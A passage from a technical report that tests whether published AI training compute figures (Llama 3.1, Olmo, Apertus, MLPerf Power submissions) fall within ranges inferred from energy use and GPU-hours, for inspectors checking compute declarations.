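For H100 systems, 1.0 to 1.3 kilowatts per GPU is a reasonable assumption for hard training; Epoch AI's factor for peak demand would give almost 1.3. If Llama 3.1 405B's servers drew that much, a meter would have recorded far more than Meta's formula implies, and the chip-known range would move up:

| System power per GPU | MWh at the equipment | Chip-known range (FLOP) | Stated compute as a share of R |
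|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W (Meta's assumption) | 21,588 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.35 |
| 1,000 W | 30,840 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.24 |
| 1,300 W | 40,092 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.19 |

The stated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays within the range in each case but moves closer to the bottom, at 0.1 R. If the meter had read 1,300 watts, Meta could have declared as little as about half the real compute and stayed within it.

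The opposite mistake, treating the calculated 21,588 megawatt-hours as a meter reading, is more dangerous. Suppose an inspector did this and, knowing that H100 servers draw more than 700 watts per GPU, divided by 1,300 watts. The result would be 16.6 million GPU-hours instead of 30.84 million, which at 60% utilisation allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's honest figure would exceed that limit. Knowing more about the hardware would have made the inspector's estimate worse, because the energy figure was calculated at 700 watts per GPU and never included the rest of the server's power.

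## Olmo and Apertus: recent open models that report energy, hours and compute

Unlike Meta, the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, measures GPU power while training its Olmo models. It also publishes their designs, training data and logs, so anyone can reconstruct each training batch and count the tokens. Olmo therefore comes closest to a fair test, because a compute estimate based on measured power can be checked against an independent count of operations. The design and data of Apertus, a Swiss model, are just as open, but its energy figure is based on an assumed power draw.

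### The first Olmo pair

*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes two nearly identical models with about seven billion parameters. The institute trained one on AMD MI250X chips at the LUMI supercomputer and the other on Nvidia A100s in Australia. During each run, the team measured the power draw of a single server every 25 milliseconds, averaged the readings over the run and multiplied the average by the number of servers.

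The paper says that the team then multiplied by a PUE of 1.1 and estimates 239 megawatt-hours for the pair. However, 239 is the total before that step. The paper's table lists 135 megawatt-hours for the LUMI run and 104 for the twin, which add up to 239, and the twin's emissions show that overhead still has to be added:

104 MWh × 1.1 × 610 g per kWh = 69.8 tonnes

This matches the published 69.78 tonnes. Including overhead, the two models used about 263 megawatt-hours. A later report on the same models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), lists 149 and 114 megawatt-hours, also including overhead.

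The 2024 paper is also unclear about what the team metered. Its text refers to the power of a node, meaning a whole server, but the table's heading is "GPU Power Consumption". The 2025 report states that its measurements cover only the GPUs and calls the results a lower bound. If the same holds for the first pair, the 239 megawatt-hours leave out CPUs, memory and fans.

Training compute can be calculated from the model's size and the number of training tokens. Each of the model's 32 layers has about 202 million parameters, and the input and output tables for its vocabulary add 412 million, for a total of 6.9 billion. The LUMI model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens and the twin on two trillion. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this gives 1.02 × 10²³ FLOP for the LUMI model and 8.3 × 10²² FLOP for the twin.

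### Olmo 2 and its siblings

The institute trained its next models on H100s in Texas and Iowa. Morrison and colleagues again logged the power use of one server per run, more than once a second, and multiplied it by the number of servers, which ranged from 2 to 128. They used a PUE of 1.2 for Texas and 1.12 for Iowa.

The total listed for Olmo 2 13B, the only model trained in Iowa, needs correcting. It is given as 230 megawatt-hours, but the model's carbon emissions and water consumption both imply 288. Most likely, the GPUs used 257 megawatt-hours and someone divided by the PUE instead of multiplying, since 257 × 1.12 = 288 and 257 ÷ 1.12 = 229. The table below uses 257.

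The ranges are new calculations from the published inputs. Except for the first pair, parameter counts are the developers' rounded sizes, so useful compute could be off by a few percent for the larger models and by more for the small ones. R is the reference amount, the FLOP that the hardware would perform with the energy if it ran at rated power and peak speed.

| Model | Chip | GPU energy without PUE (MWh) | Tokens (trillions) | Useful compute (FLOP) | Chip-known range (FLOP) | Share of R |
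|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | MI250X | 135 | 2.46 | 1.02 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² to 4.5 × 10²³ | 0.27 |
| Olmo 7B twin | A100 | 104 | 2 | 8.3 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²² to 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.28 |
| Olmo 1B | H100 | 25 | 3 | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² to 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.14 |
| Olmo 2 7B | H100 | 131 | 4 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²² to 8.0 × 10²³ | 0.25 |
| Olmo 2 13B | H100 | 257 | 5.6 | 4.4 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 |
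| OLMoE | H100 | 45 | 5 | 3.0 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² to 2.7 × 10²³ | 0.13 |

All six models pass. Neither paper gives GPU-hours for the individual runs, so the narrower hours-known range is not available.

OLMoE shows that a pass can mean little. The model is a mixture of experts with seven billion parameters, of which it uses about one billion per token. An outsider who mistakenly calculated compute from all seven billion would get 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is seven times too high but still inside the range.

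The passes also depend on leaving out the energy used by the rest of the server. In their later work on Olmo 3, the developers multiply GPU energy by 1.74 to include it. Applying that factor to the H100 models would lower Olmo 2 7B from 0.25 R to 0.15 R, which is still within the range. Olmo 1B and OLMoE would drop to about 0.08 R, just below the range, although rounding in their sizes could account for most of the shortfall.

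### Olmo 3 32B worked through

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports GPU-hours and energy for every stage of Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pre-training the larger model took 1,050,287 GPU-hours on H100s in Texas and an estimated 1,422,705 kilowatt-hours of data-center energy. Dividing the energy by the GPU-hours gives an average of 1,355 watts per GPU, almost twice the H100's rated 700 watts.

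Only about half of those 1,355 watts comes from measurement. The authors metered GPU power, multiplied it by 1.74 for the rest of the computing equipment, using an estimate from Epoch AI, and multiplied again by the data center's PUE of 1.2. Working backwards:

1,355 W ÷ 1.2 = 1,129 W for the GPU and its share of the other equipment

1,129 W ÷ 1.74 = 649 W for the GPU alone

The GPUs therefore ran at 93% of their rated power. The system power of 1,129 watts is 1.6 times the GPUs' rated power and within the assumed limits, but it is an estimate. BLOOM's older servers drew only 1.1 times their chips' rated power with everything included.

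Both models pass both tests:

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours for pre-training | 234,475 | 1,050,287 |
| Data-center energy (MWh) | 304 | 1,423 |
| Tokens (trillions) | 6 | 6 |
| Useful compute (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.15 × 10²⁴ |
| Hours-known range (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10²³ to 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²³ to 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-known range (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
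| Utilisation | 30% | 31% |

The GPU-hours result is a real test, because nothing suggests that the institute calculated the hours from the token count. If it had declared less than 65% or more than 1.9 times the 32B model's real compute, the figure would have fallen outside the hours-known range. The chip-known range would have included any figure from half to six times the real compute.

The energy figure adds less information than it seems to, because it appears to be the GPU-hours multiplied by an average power. A mistake in the hours would therefore carry over into the energy. The metering contributes only the 649 watts, which is valuable because it is measured rather than assumed.

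### What metering one server leaves uncertain

GPUs in a large training run work in step because each has to wait for the others' results, so one server should be a good sample while all of them are working. If the metered GPUs averaged 649 watts and no GPU in the cluster could sustain more than its rated 700, the average across the cluster was at most 8% higher.

Errors in the other direction could be larger. The LUMI run used "up to" 256 servers, so multiplying one server's average by 256 would overstate the energy if the cluster was smaller for part of the run. Readings from one server may also miss breakdowns in others, or the metered server may itself break down. Power changes quickly even in normal operation. During the training of Olmo 2 7B, each GPU drew more than 600 watts while working and little more than 100 while the software saved a checkpoint. Occasional readings could miss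 these drops, which frequent readings capture.

The largest uncertainty is how much power equipment other than the GPUs drew. The factor of 1.74 adds 480 watts per GPU for this equipment, but nobody measured that power in this cluster. If the equipment drew half as much, the chip-known range for Olmo 3 32B would move down by 21%.

A fixed factor is especially doubtful when GPUs are idle for part of the time. During one later stage of training, Olmo 3's GPUs averaged 212 watts, so the same factor implies only 157 watts for the rest of the server. Processors, memory and network equipment are unlikely to use two thirds less power just because the GPUs are less busy.

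### Later stages of training

That later stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and the training software adjusts the model to make correct answers more likely. One group of GPUs generates the answers and another, the trainer, adjusts the model. Morrison and colleagues report that the trainer was idle about 75% of the time because generating the answers took so long.

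Their figures are enough to calculate utilisation for most training stages of the 32B reasoning model. The percentages below use the rule of 6, which understates utilisation in the stages with long texts. Fine-tuning here means training on worked examples of reasoning, and mid-training means training on selected data. The institute ran each of these two stages twice, and the table shows the first run of each.

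| Stage | Tokens (billions) | GPU-hours | Watts per GPU | Utilisation | Share of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6,000 | 1,050,287 | 649 | 31% | 0.19 |
| Mid-training | 100 | 14,549 | 668 | 37% | 0.22 |
| Extension to longer texts | 50 | 23,497 | 541 | 11% | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.1 | 9,015 | 660 | 13% | 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning, trainer | 18.7 | 27,400 | 212 | 4% | 0.07 |

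The last three stages fall below both ranges. An outsider who applied the 20% minimum to the trainer's hours would overestimate its useful compute at least fivefold. The error has little effect on the total for Olmo 3 32B, because pre-training used most of the GPU-hours, but the effect would be larger for a developer that spent more of its budget on reinforcement learning.

The energy for generating answers was probably calculated rather than measured, because in all four models it works out to 600 watts per GPU, a round number reported as an estimate. Generating answers took 68,500 GPU-hours for the 32B reasoning model. The rule of 6 does not apply to this stage because generating text needs only forward passes.

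### Apertus: hours and energy for different periods

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) put this model's training at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around six million GPU-hours and five gigawatt-hours.

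The FLOP figure is independent of the other two. The team published the short program used to calculate it, which adds up the operations in each layer. Repeating the calculation by hand gives the same 6.74 × 10²⁴. The rule of 6 gives 6.4 × 10²⁴, or 6% less, mainly because it leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another. The program may slightly overstate these operations, since it counts a comparison between each token and all 4,096 in the sequence, while a model of this kind compares each token only with itself and earlier ones. Halving the count for this part would lower the total by about 4%.

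The energy figure is not a meter reading, and it does not describe the run that took place. The authors estimate that, with everything set up properly, a team could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 Grace-Hopper modules, each of which combines an H100-type GPU with an ordinary processor. They then assume 560 watts per module:

4,096 modules × 90 days × 24 hours = 8.85 million module-hours

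8.85 million module-hours × 560 W = 4.95 GWh

The six million GPU-hours cover less. The authors call this number an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime, early performance problems and the time needed to load the model. The 90 days include an allowance for overheads. The two figures therefore imply different utilisation rates for the same amount of compute:

| Basis | Module-hours (millions) | Energy at 560 W (GWh) | Hours-known range (FLOP) | Utilisation |
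|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported GPU-hours | 6.0 | 3.4 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 32% |
| 90 days on 4,096 modules | 8.85 | 5.0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 21% |

Apertus passes with either period, but with the longer one it is only 7% above the bottom of the passing range. Even the better result may not be an independent check, because the team may have calculated the GPU-hours from the token count, as Meta may have done for LLaMA-65B. In a scaling test on 4,096 GPUs, the software processed 723 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the reported "around 6 million".

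The five gigawatt-hours cover only the modules, so calculating the chip-known range doesn't require dividing them by PUE. With the H100's 700 watts as the rating, the range is 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It contains both the declared figure, which is 0.27 R, and the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What a power cap changes

The supercomputing centre limited each module to 660 watts, which is less than the H100's rated power even though the module also contains a CPU. Dividing 4.95 gigawatt-hours by six million GPU-hours gives about 825 watts per module. This passes the usual check that the result is between half and twice the rated power, but it exceeds the limit because the energy and GPU-hour figures cover different periods.

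An inspector who knew the power cap could also narrow the chip-known range. The usual lower end assumes that each accelerator's share of the system draws 1,400 watts. If the maximum is 660 watts, the same energy must have powered at least 7.5 million module-hours, and at 20% utilisation the lower end rises from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The range narrows from a factor of 12 to a factor of under 6. This works only if the energy is measured at the modules, because a meter for the whole building would include network and storage equipment that the cap does not cover. The inspector would also need some assurance that the operator had kept the cap in place, since it is a setting the operator can change.

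The cap also makes the published peak speed less meaningful. A chip short of power lowers its clock speed, so the modules may have been unable to reach 989 trillion FLOP/s under load. Utilisation of 32% would then be a larger share of the speed they could reach. To get more speed from the same power, the Swiss engineers switched on an Nvidia feature that shifts power from the chip's memory to its computing cores. Training sped up, but an electricity meter would not register the change.

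The number format can have a similar effect. While training the 8B version of Apertus, the team switched most of the large multiplications to 8-bit arithmetic, which raised speed by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU. The switch also doubles the data-sheet peak, so utilisation fell from about 34% of the 16-bit peak to 21% of the 8-bit peak. After 300 billion tokens the model's prediction error had risen noticeably, and the team went back to the earlier format.

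### Three other disclosures from 2026

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of the original Apertus models on text, images and audio. The 8B model was trained on about four trillion more tokens and the 70B model on about two trillion. By the rule of 6, this added 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP for the 8B model and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the 70B model. A meter reading for the new runs alone would not cover the original training, which used much more compute.

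*EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours on A100s and 5.7 × 10²² FLOP for another open model. The developers calculated the FLOP by multiplying the hours by the average speed, so comparing the two figures is not a test. The FLOP total corresponds to 20% utilisation, the assumed minimum. The developers use this total to show that the model is below the EU threshold. The hours alone support that conclusion, because even at peak speed the chips could have performed at most 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in that time.

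The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) provides better evidence that the 20% minimum may be too high. Pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips reached 21% of peak in steady running and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The average covers only steps the chips executed, so including time spent waiting for repairs would lower it further. Like Lucie and Llama 3.1 8B, Beam would fall below the hours-known range, this time because it used a new chip whose peak speed is more than twice the H100's.

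### What a site meter would have recorded

The final runs used only a small part of Olmo 3's electricity. Morrison and colleagues count 1.49 million GPU-hours for all final runs and 6.85 million for development, which includes experiments, failed runs and comparisons of designs. Development therefore took 82% of the GPU-hours and the final runs 18%. For BLOOM, the final run used 37% of the energy. Development's share has risen more steeply than Morrison and colleagues suggest. They say it was about half of the total for their previous models, but their 2025 report gives 459 megawatt-hours for development and 913 for final runs, which makes it a third.

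All of this work took place on one cluster in Texas. The published emissions imply about 8,300 megawatt-hours for development, in addition to 1,947 for the final runs. If an inspector read the resulting 10,250 megawatt-hours from a site meter and attributed them all to the released models, the chip-known range would be 4.3 × 10²⁴ to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper end five times the EU threshold. By the rule of 6, the final runs took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the lower end, so an honest declaration of that figure would look too low, as with BLOOM's project total.

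The same meter would not have measured the electricity used to generate the synthetic training data. The institute generated this data on Frontier, an American supercomputer with MI250X chips, using 4.9 million GPU-hours. That figure counts the two processors in each MI250X as separate GPUs, so the number of chip-hours is half as large. The paper's estimate of about 2,030 megawatt-hours assumes 200 watts per processor and applies the Texas cluster's overhead factors. By this estimate, generating the data took more electricity than all the final runs combined.

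The chips could have performed 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed, but the actual amount is uncertain because nobody has published their utilisation. At 20%, the total would be 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, almost half the compute of the final runs. The European Commission counts synthetic data towards a model's training compute only if the data is not public, so a developer as open as the Allen Institute could leave much of this computation out, while a company that kept its data secret would have to include it. An inspector would then have to find the second site. Adding Frontier's electricity to the Texas total and treating it all as H100 energy would introduce another error, because, according to the chips' data sheets, the H100 can perform 1.8 times as many operations as the MI250X for the same electricity.

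## MLPerf Power: the same training task on different systems

The cases so far each compare one training run with its own energy figure. MLPerf Training, a benchmark organised by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares different systems on the same task. Submitters train a specified model until it reaches a specified quality, and MLCommons publishes how long each system took. The closed division also prescribes training settings, which the open division lets submitters change. AIwire (2024) reported that the June 2024 round added optional power measurement.

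The power results cover whole servers, whereas Olmo 3's developers metered only the GPUs.

### What the energy figure covers

According to *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024), submitters measure power with the sensors built into their servers, because attaching a separate meter to each of thousands of servers is impractical. Where using the sensors isn't feasible, submitters may read the unit that distributes power to several servers, provided all of them are working on the task. Software then adds up the power readings between the start and stop times in the training log, which leaves out setup and data preparation.

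Network switches often have poorer sensors, so submitters may estimate the switches' power if they document their method. The measurement includes the fans in an air-cooled server because they draw power from the server, but it excludes external storage and liquid cooling supplied by the building. MLPerf leaves out PUE because it describes the building and is hard to verify, so MLPerf's energy totals go into the formula for training compute without being divided by PUE.

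Tschand and colleagues put the clusters with power results at up to 500 kilowatts, and estimate about 10 megawatts for the largest training submissions that reported only time. Of the 1,841 power results they analyse, 12 are for training. All 12 probably come from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that cools its servers by immersing them in fluid. The company's *Global leadership* calls it the "first and only submitter of power data" for that round. Three of the company's employees are also co-authors of the MLPerf Power paper.

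### 64 times the GPUs, 3.8 times the energy

In the paper's main training result, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B with 64 times as many accelerators took 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy. If the work had divided perfectly among the accelerators, the energy would have stayed the same.

The underlying submissions can be identified from Firmus' *MLPerf® Training V4.0*, which presents Sustainable Metal Cloud's results for 8, 64 and 512 H100s in Singapore. From the smallest system to the largest, energy rises by a factor of 3.84, from 12.1 to 46.6 megajoules, and training time falls by 92.8%. The GPU-hours and watts per GPU below are calculated from the published totals.

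| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs | 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 29.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| GPU-hours | 3.9 | 5.8 | 17.9 |
| Energy (megajoules) | 12.1 | 20.6 | 46.6 |
| Server power per GPU (watts) | 843 | 731 | 593 |
| Estimated switch power per GPU (watts) | none | 252 | 116 |

From 8 to 512 GPUs, GPU-hours rose by a factor of 4.6. The servers' power per GPU fell by 30%, and the switches added about 20% to the servers' energy. Together, these changes multiply energy use by 3.9, slightly more than the headline figure because the breakdown leaves out losses in converting the power supply to direct current.

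The switch power is the least reliable input. Firmus describes a rule that assigns the task a share of each switch's 1,610 watts based on the share of ports it uses. Applied as written, the rule gives 4.8 kilowatts for eight servers and 30.6 for 64, but the page lists 16.1 and 59.6. With the rule's lower values, energy would still have risen by a factor of about 3.6, so most of the increase does not depend on the listed switch power.

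### Larger batches or waiting GPUs

Tschand and colleagues attribute the increase to communication between accelerators, lower utilisation and the switches, but they leave out batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Large clusters need large batches to keep every GPU busy. Beyond a certain size, the extra sequences improve each adjustment only slightly, so the model has to process more text in total to reach the same quality. Unlike communication delays, which make the same arithmetic take longer, this increases the amount of arithmetic the GPUs do.

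The published totals don't separate these two causes, but the fall in server power puts a rough upper limit on the effect of batch size. BLOOM's idle servers drew 37% of their full power. If waiting servers drew the same share here, the GPUs in the largest system were working for about 53% of the time, or 9.5 GPU-hours, which is 2.4 times the work of the single server. Larger batches could therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.4 out of the 4.6, and waiting would account for the remaining factor of 1.9. GPUs waiting for data usually draw more power than idle ones, which would lower the limit for batch size further. By the same calculation, the 64-GPU system did at most 1.2 times the single server's work.

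Batch size can matter much more in other tasks. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the manufacturer HPE describes three runs of the Llama 3.1 405B task on a single rack of Nvidia GB300 chips. The first took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the software gradually increases the size of its adjustments, cut this to 158 minutes. Using smaller batches as well cut it to 50 minutes. HPE infers a tenfold energy saving from the times. Because the hardware was the same, nearly all of the saving must have come from reaching the target with less computation. MLPerf fixes the quality of the result, but two submissions that reach it may have used very different amounts of compute.

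### Counting operations when most parameters are frozen

MLPerf does not report FLOP, so they must be calculated from the model and the text it processed. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token would overstate the compute here because the task uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to each layer. NVIDIA's *Llama 2 70B LoRA* reports that these matrices have about 55 million parameters, or 0.08% of the model.

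Calculating how each parameter should change takes 2 of the usual 6 FLOP. Frozen parameters don't need this calculation, but the error still has to pass back through their layers to reach the added matrices in earlier ones, which leaves 4 FLOP. The added matrices need all 6, but they are so small that this raises the total by only 0.1%.

Each training sequence has 8,192 tokens. According to MLCommons' *Introduction to MLPerf Training*, this was the longest that fitted on a system with eight accelerators. The compute per sequence is

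4 × 7.0 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 8,192 tokens = 2.29 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Firmus doesn't list the number of sequences, so the calculation below assumes 3,000 for illustration, which gives 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The order of magnitude is plausible because at 904 trillion FLOP/s each, the speed per H100 that NVIDIA reported for another task in the same round, eight GPUs could have processed at most 5,500 sequences in 29.1 minutes.

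For the single server, the energy gives a reference amount of

R = 12.1 × 10⁶ J ÷ 700 W × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The table applies the same calculation to all three systems, using the H100's 16-bit peak.

| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs | 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-known range (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ to 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ to 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ to 7.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Hours-known range (FLOP) | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ to 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |
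| Share of R with 3,000 sequences | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Utilisation with 3,000 sequences | 50% | 34% | 11% |

The single server is inside both ranges. It would stay inside the chip-known range for any assumed number of sequences from about 750 to 9,000, so that result doesn't depend much on the assumption. The hours-known range is stricter and allows about 1,200 to 3,600 sequences.

With 3,000 sequences, the largest system's compute is only just inside the chip-known range and about half the minimum of the hours-known range. If larger batches raised the number of sequences by the full factor of 2.4, utilisation would be 26% and the run would pass both checks. Using a sequence count from the submission logs that MLPerf publishes would turn this illustration into a proper test.

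The count also leaves out attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with a width of 8,192, so including attention adds about 12% to the count if the software skips comparisons with later tokens. This moves the largest system slightly further into the chip-known range, but not into the hours-known range.

### The only pretraining task with published energy

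Besides fine-tuning, which is a small job, the 2024 round included a pretraining task based on GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Sustainable Metal Cloud's *The world's first MLPerf® Training power consumption results* (2024) gives 468 kilowatt-hours for this task on 512 H100s.

Nvidia completed the same task on 512 H100s in under an hour, at 904 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. That sets an upper limit on its compute:

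512 × 904 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 3,600 s = 1.67 × 10²¹ FLOP

The upper limit of 1.67 × 10²¹ FLOP corresponds to 1.6 billion tokens by the rule of 6, about half a percent of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Sustainable Metal Cloud's 468 kilowatt-hours give a chip-known range of 2.4 × 10²⁰ to 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. If its run needed a similar amount of compute, the limit falls inside this range, at 0.70 R. This test is weaker than one based on a token count because the compute comes from another company's speed and time.

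The hours-known range fails for Nvidia's run if an outsider uses the 16-bit peak. The run's 904 trillion FLOP/s would be a utilisation of 91%, so the top of the range would be a third below the real figure. Nvidia lists 8-bit software among the reasons for its speed, and utilisation was 46% against the 8-bit peak, well within the limits. Using the 16-bit peak here makes the estimates too low, which is worse for an inspector looking for undeclared compute than the overestimates that the 8-bit peak risked for Llama 4.

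### Efficiency gains and a fixed conversion rate

An inspector might prefer to skip the chip details and multiply energy by a fixed number of FLOP per joule. Two widely quoted results from the MLPerf Power paper suggest that this number would quickly go out of date, but both concern inference, the use of a finished model, and don't measure gains in training.

Software changes alone improved efficiency by up to 28% on a single small system running ResNet, an image-recognition model, over four benchmark versions. Speed barely changed while power fell. An inspector who kept using the original rate to convert energy to compute would have underestimated the system's later compute by 22%.

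The other is a gain of up to 70% from quantization, storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits. The figure appears to come from BERT, a language model that MLPerf tests at two levels of accuracy. At the higher level, systems using 16-bit numbers were about 50% as efficient as at the lower level. Systems with newer chips that could use 8-bit numbers reached about 85%, which is 1.7 times as high. A conversion rate measured before such a change would be 41% too low after it.

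The same paper compares data-center systems with identical hardware in successive inference rounds. Efficiency improved by more than 50% in 18% of the comparisons, so the effect of software can exceed 28%.

There is less evidence from training. After its GPT-3 submission, Sustainable Metal Cloud turned on VBOOST, an Nvidia power setting. Energy use fell by 4%, from 468 to 451 kilowatt-hours, and performance rose by 7%. If the task needed the same compute both times, the servers did about 4% more computation per joule while drawing slightly more power.

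Work per joule can also stay almost constant when power and speed change a great deal. The benchmarking company KRAI ran the LoRA task in 2026 on GH200 modules in the British supercomputer Isambard AI and on H200 servers. According to its statement in MLCommons' collection, the GH200s drew about 510 watts and the H200s about 700, but the GH200s took 30% to 35% longer. Multiplying power by time gives only 2% to 5% less energy for the GH200s. An estimate based on energy would therefore differ little between the two systems, but one based on GPU-hours would differ more, because the GH200s did about a quarter less work per hour.

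These changes all fit within the range for cases where the chip is known. A single conversion rate has no such margin, so it would need regular updates for each chip and number format, and even then it would describe only well-tuned systems.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

Few submitters have followed Sustainable Metal Cloud in reporting power. In June 2025, MLCommons (2025) announced 201 training results from 20 organisations and highlighted Lenovo's first power submissions. Genkina notes in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that Lenovo was the only submitter to include power measurements, which made power comparisons within the round impossible.

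Genkina gives the energy for fine-tuning a language model on "two Blackwell GPUs" as 6.11 gigajoules, or 1,698 kilowatt-hours. That can't be right, because two GPUs drawing a kilowatt each would take 35 days to use that much, and these tasks take minutes. The Blackwell system that Lenovo (2025) describes is a single server with eight B200s. The true figure is probably 6.11 megajoules, or 1.7 kilowatt-hours, which would run a ten-kilowatt server for about ten minutes.

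If so, the B200 server used half as much energy as the eight H100s had in 2024. The data sheets imply a smaller improvement. With a rating of 1,000 watts and a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, the B200 should do 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100. Better software, shorter number formats or fewer sequences could account for the rest. With these ratings and the same 3,000 sequences, the run would be at 0.50 R, well inside the chip-known range.

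| Round | Task | System | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 8 H100s | 12.1 MJ (3.4 kWh) |
| 2024 | GPT-3 175B pretraining | 512 H100s | 1,685 MJ (468 kWh) |
| 2025 | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | Probably 8 B200s | Probably 6.1 MJ (1.7 kWh) |

The later announcements mention no power results for training. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) covers 65 systems from 20 organisations in November 2025, and MLCommons (2026) covers 95 systems from 24 organisations in June 2026. The June round added two mixture-of-experts models for pretraining, including DeepSeek-V3. HPE and KRAI discuss energy or power in their statements for that round, but no submitter describes a formal power submission. Power submissions are only slightly more common for inference, where insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025)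 counts two.

Measurements from the newest chips would be especially useful because number formats have become harder to guess. Submitters in 2026 used several methods of training with 4-bit numbers. On a B200, the 4-bit peak is four times the 16-bit peak, so not knowing the format would increase the width of an outsider's chip-known range from 12 to 48. Training speed also doesn't show how much energy use has changed. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems, partly because they could draw more power.

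### How far the benchmark resembles real training

MLPerf is especially useful because one company ran the same task with the same type of chip on three sizes of cluster, and other members reviewed the results. None of the disclosures by model developers isolates cluster size. Tschand and colleagues warn that a chip's rated power often greatly overestimates consumption. In the single-server run, however, the H100 rating of 700 watts was 17% below the server's power per GPU. Ratings for whole servers do overestimate consumption. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found a peak of 8.4 kilowatts in a machine rated at 10.2 kilowatts.

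Other features make the results look better than ordinary training would. The longest of the three LoRA runs took 29 minutes, so it was unlikely to meet the kind of hardware failure that interrupted BLOOM about once a week. Engineers tune their software for these tasks, and the energy total leaves out everything before training starts. Submitting energy results is also voluntary, so companies with poor efficiency can report only their times. Sustainable Metal Cloud sells immersion cooling, so it had a commercial reason to publish. Its claim to perform about 30% better than air-cooled H100 servers can't be checked against rivals' energy results, because no rival submitted any in that round.

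The results are most useful to an inspector as evidence about the upper end of the range. The GPT-3 task reached at most 0.70 R under favourable conditions, while the range extends to 1.2 R. A months-long run on the same chips would probably not do more computation per joule, since it would also lose energy to breakdowns and repeated work. The benchmark provides much less evidence about the lower end, where the method failed for Lucie, Llama 3.1 8B and the later stages of Olmo 3.

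## Laboratory measurements where power and operations are both known

Companies tune their systems before submitting benchmark results, and developers rarely report how power changed during a run. In a laboratory, researchers can change one setting at a time and record both power and speed. Their experiments help show whether chips that work closer to their peak speed also draw more power, which the published runs leave open. If they do, the chip-known range is wider than necessary, because both of its ends assume the opposite.

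### One H100 server from idle to full load

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* covers a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers measured its power at the rack's power distribution units, so the figures include processors, memory and fans. They trained the image model ResNet at two batch sizes and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The watts per GPU and the ratios to the H100's 700-watt rating are this report's own calculations.

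| What the server did | Median power (kW) | Watts per GPU | Ratio to GPU rating | Energy (kWh) | Time GPUs were busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.86 | 233 | 0.33 | – | – |
| ResNet, batches of 512 images | 4.68 | 585 | 0.84 | 123 | 36% |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 images | 6.26 | 783 | 1.12 | 30 | 77% |
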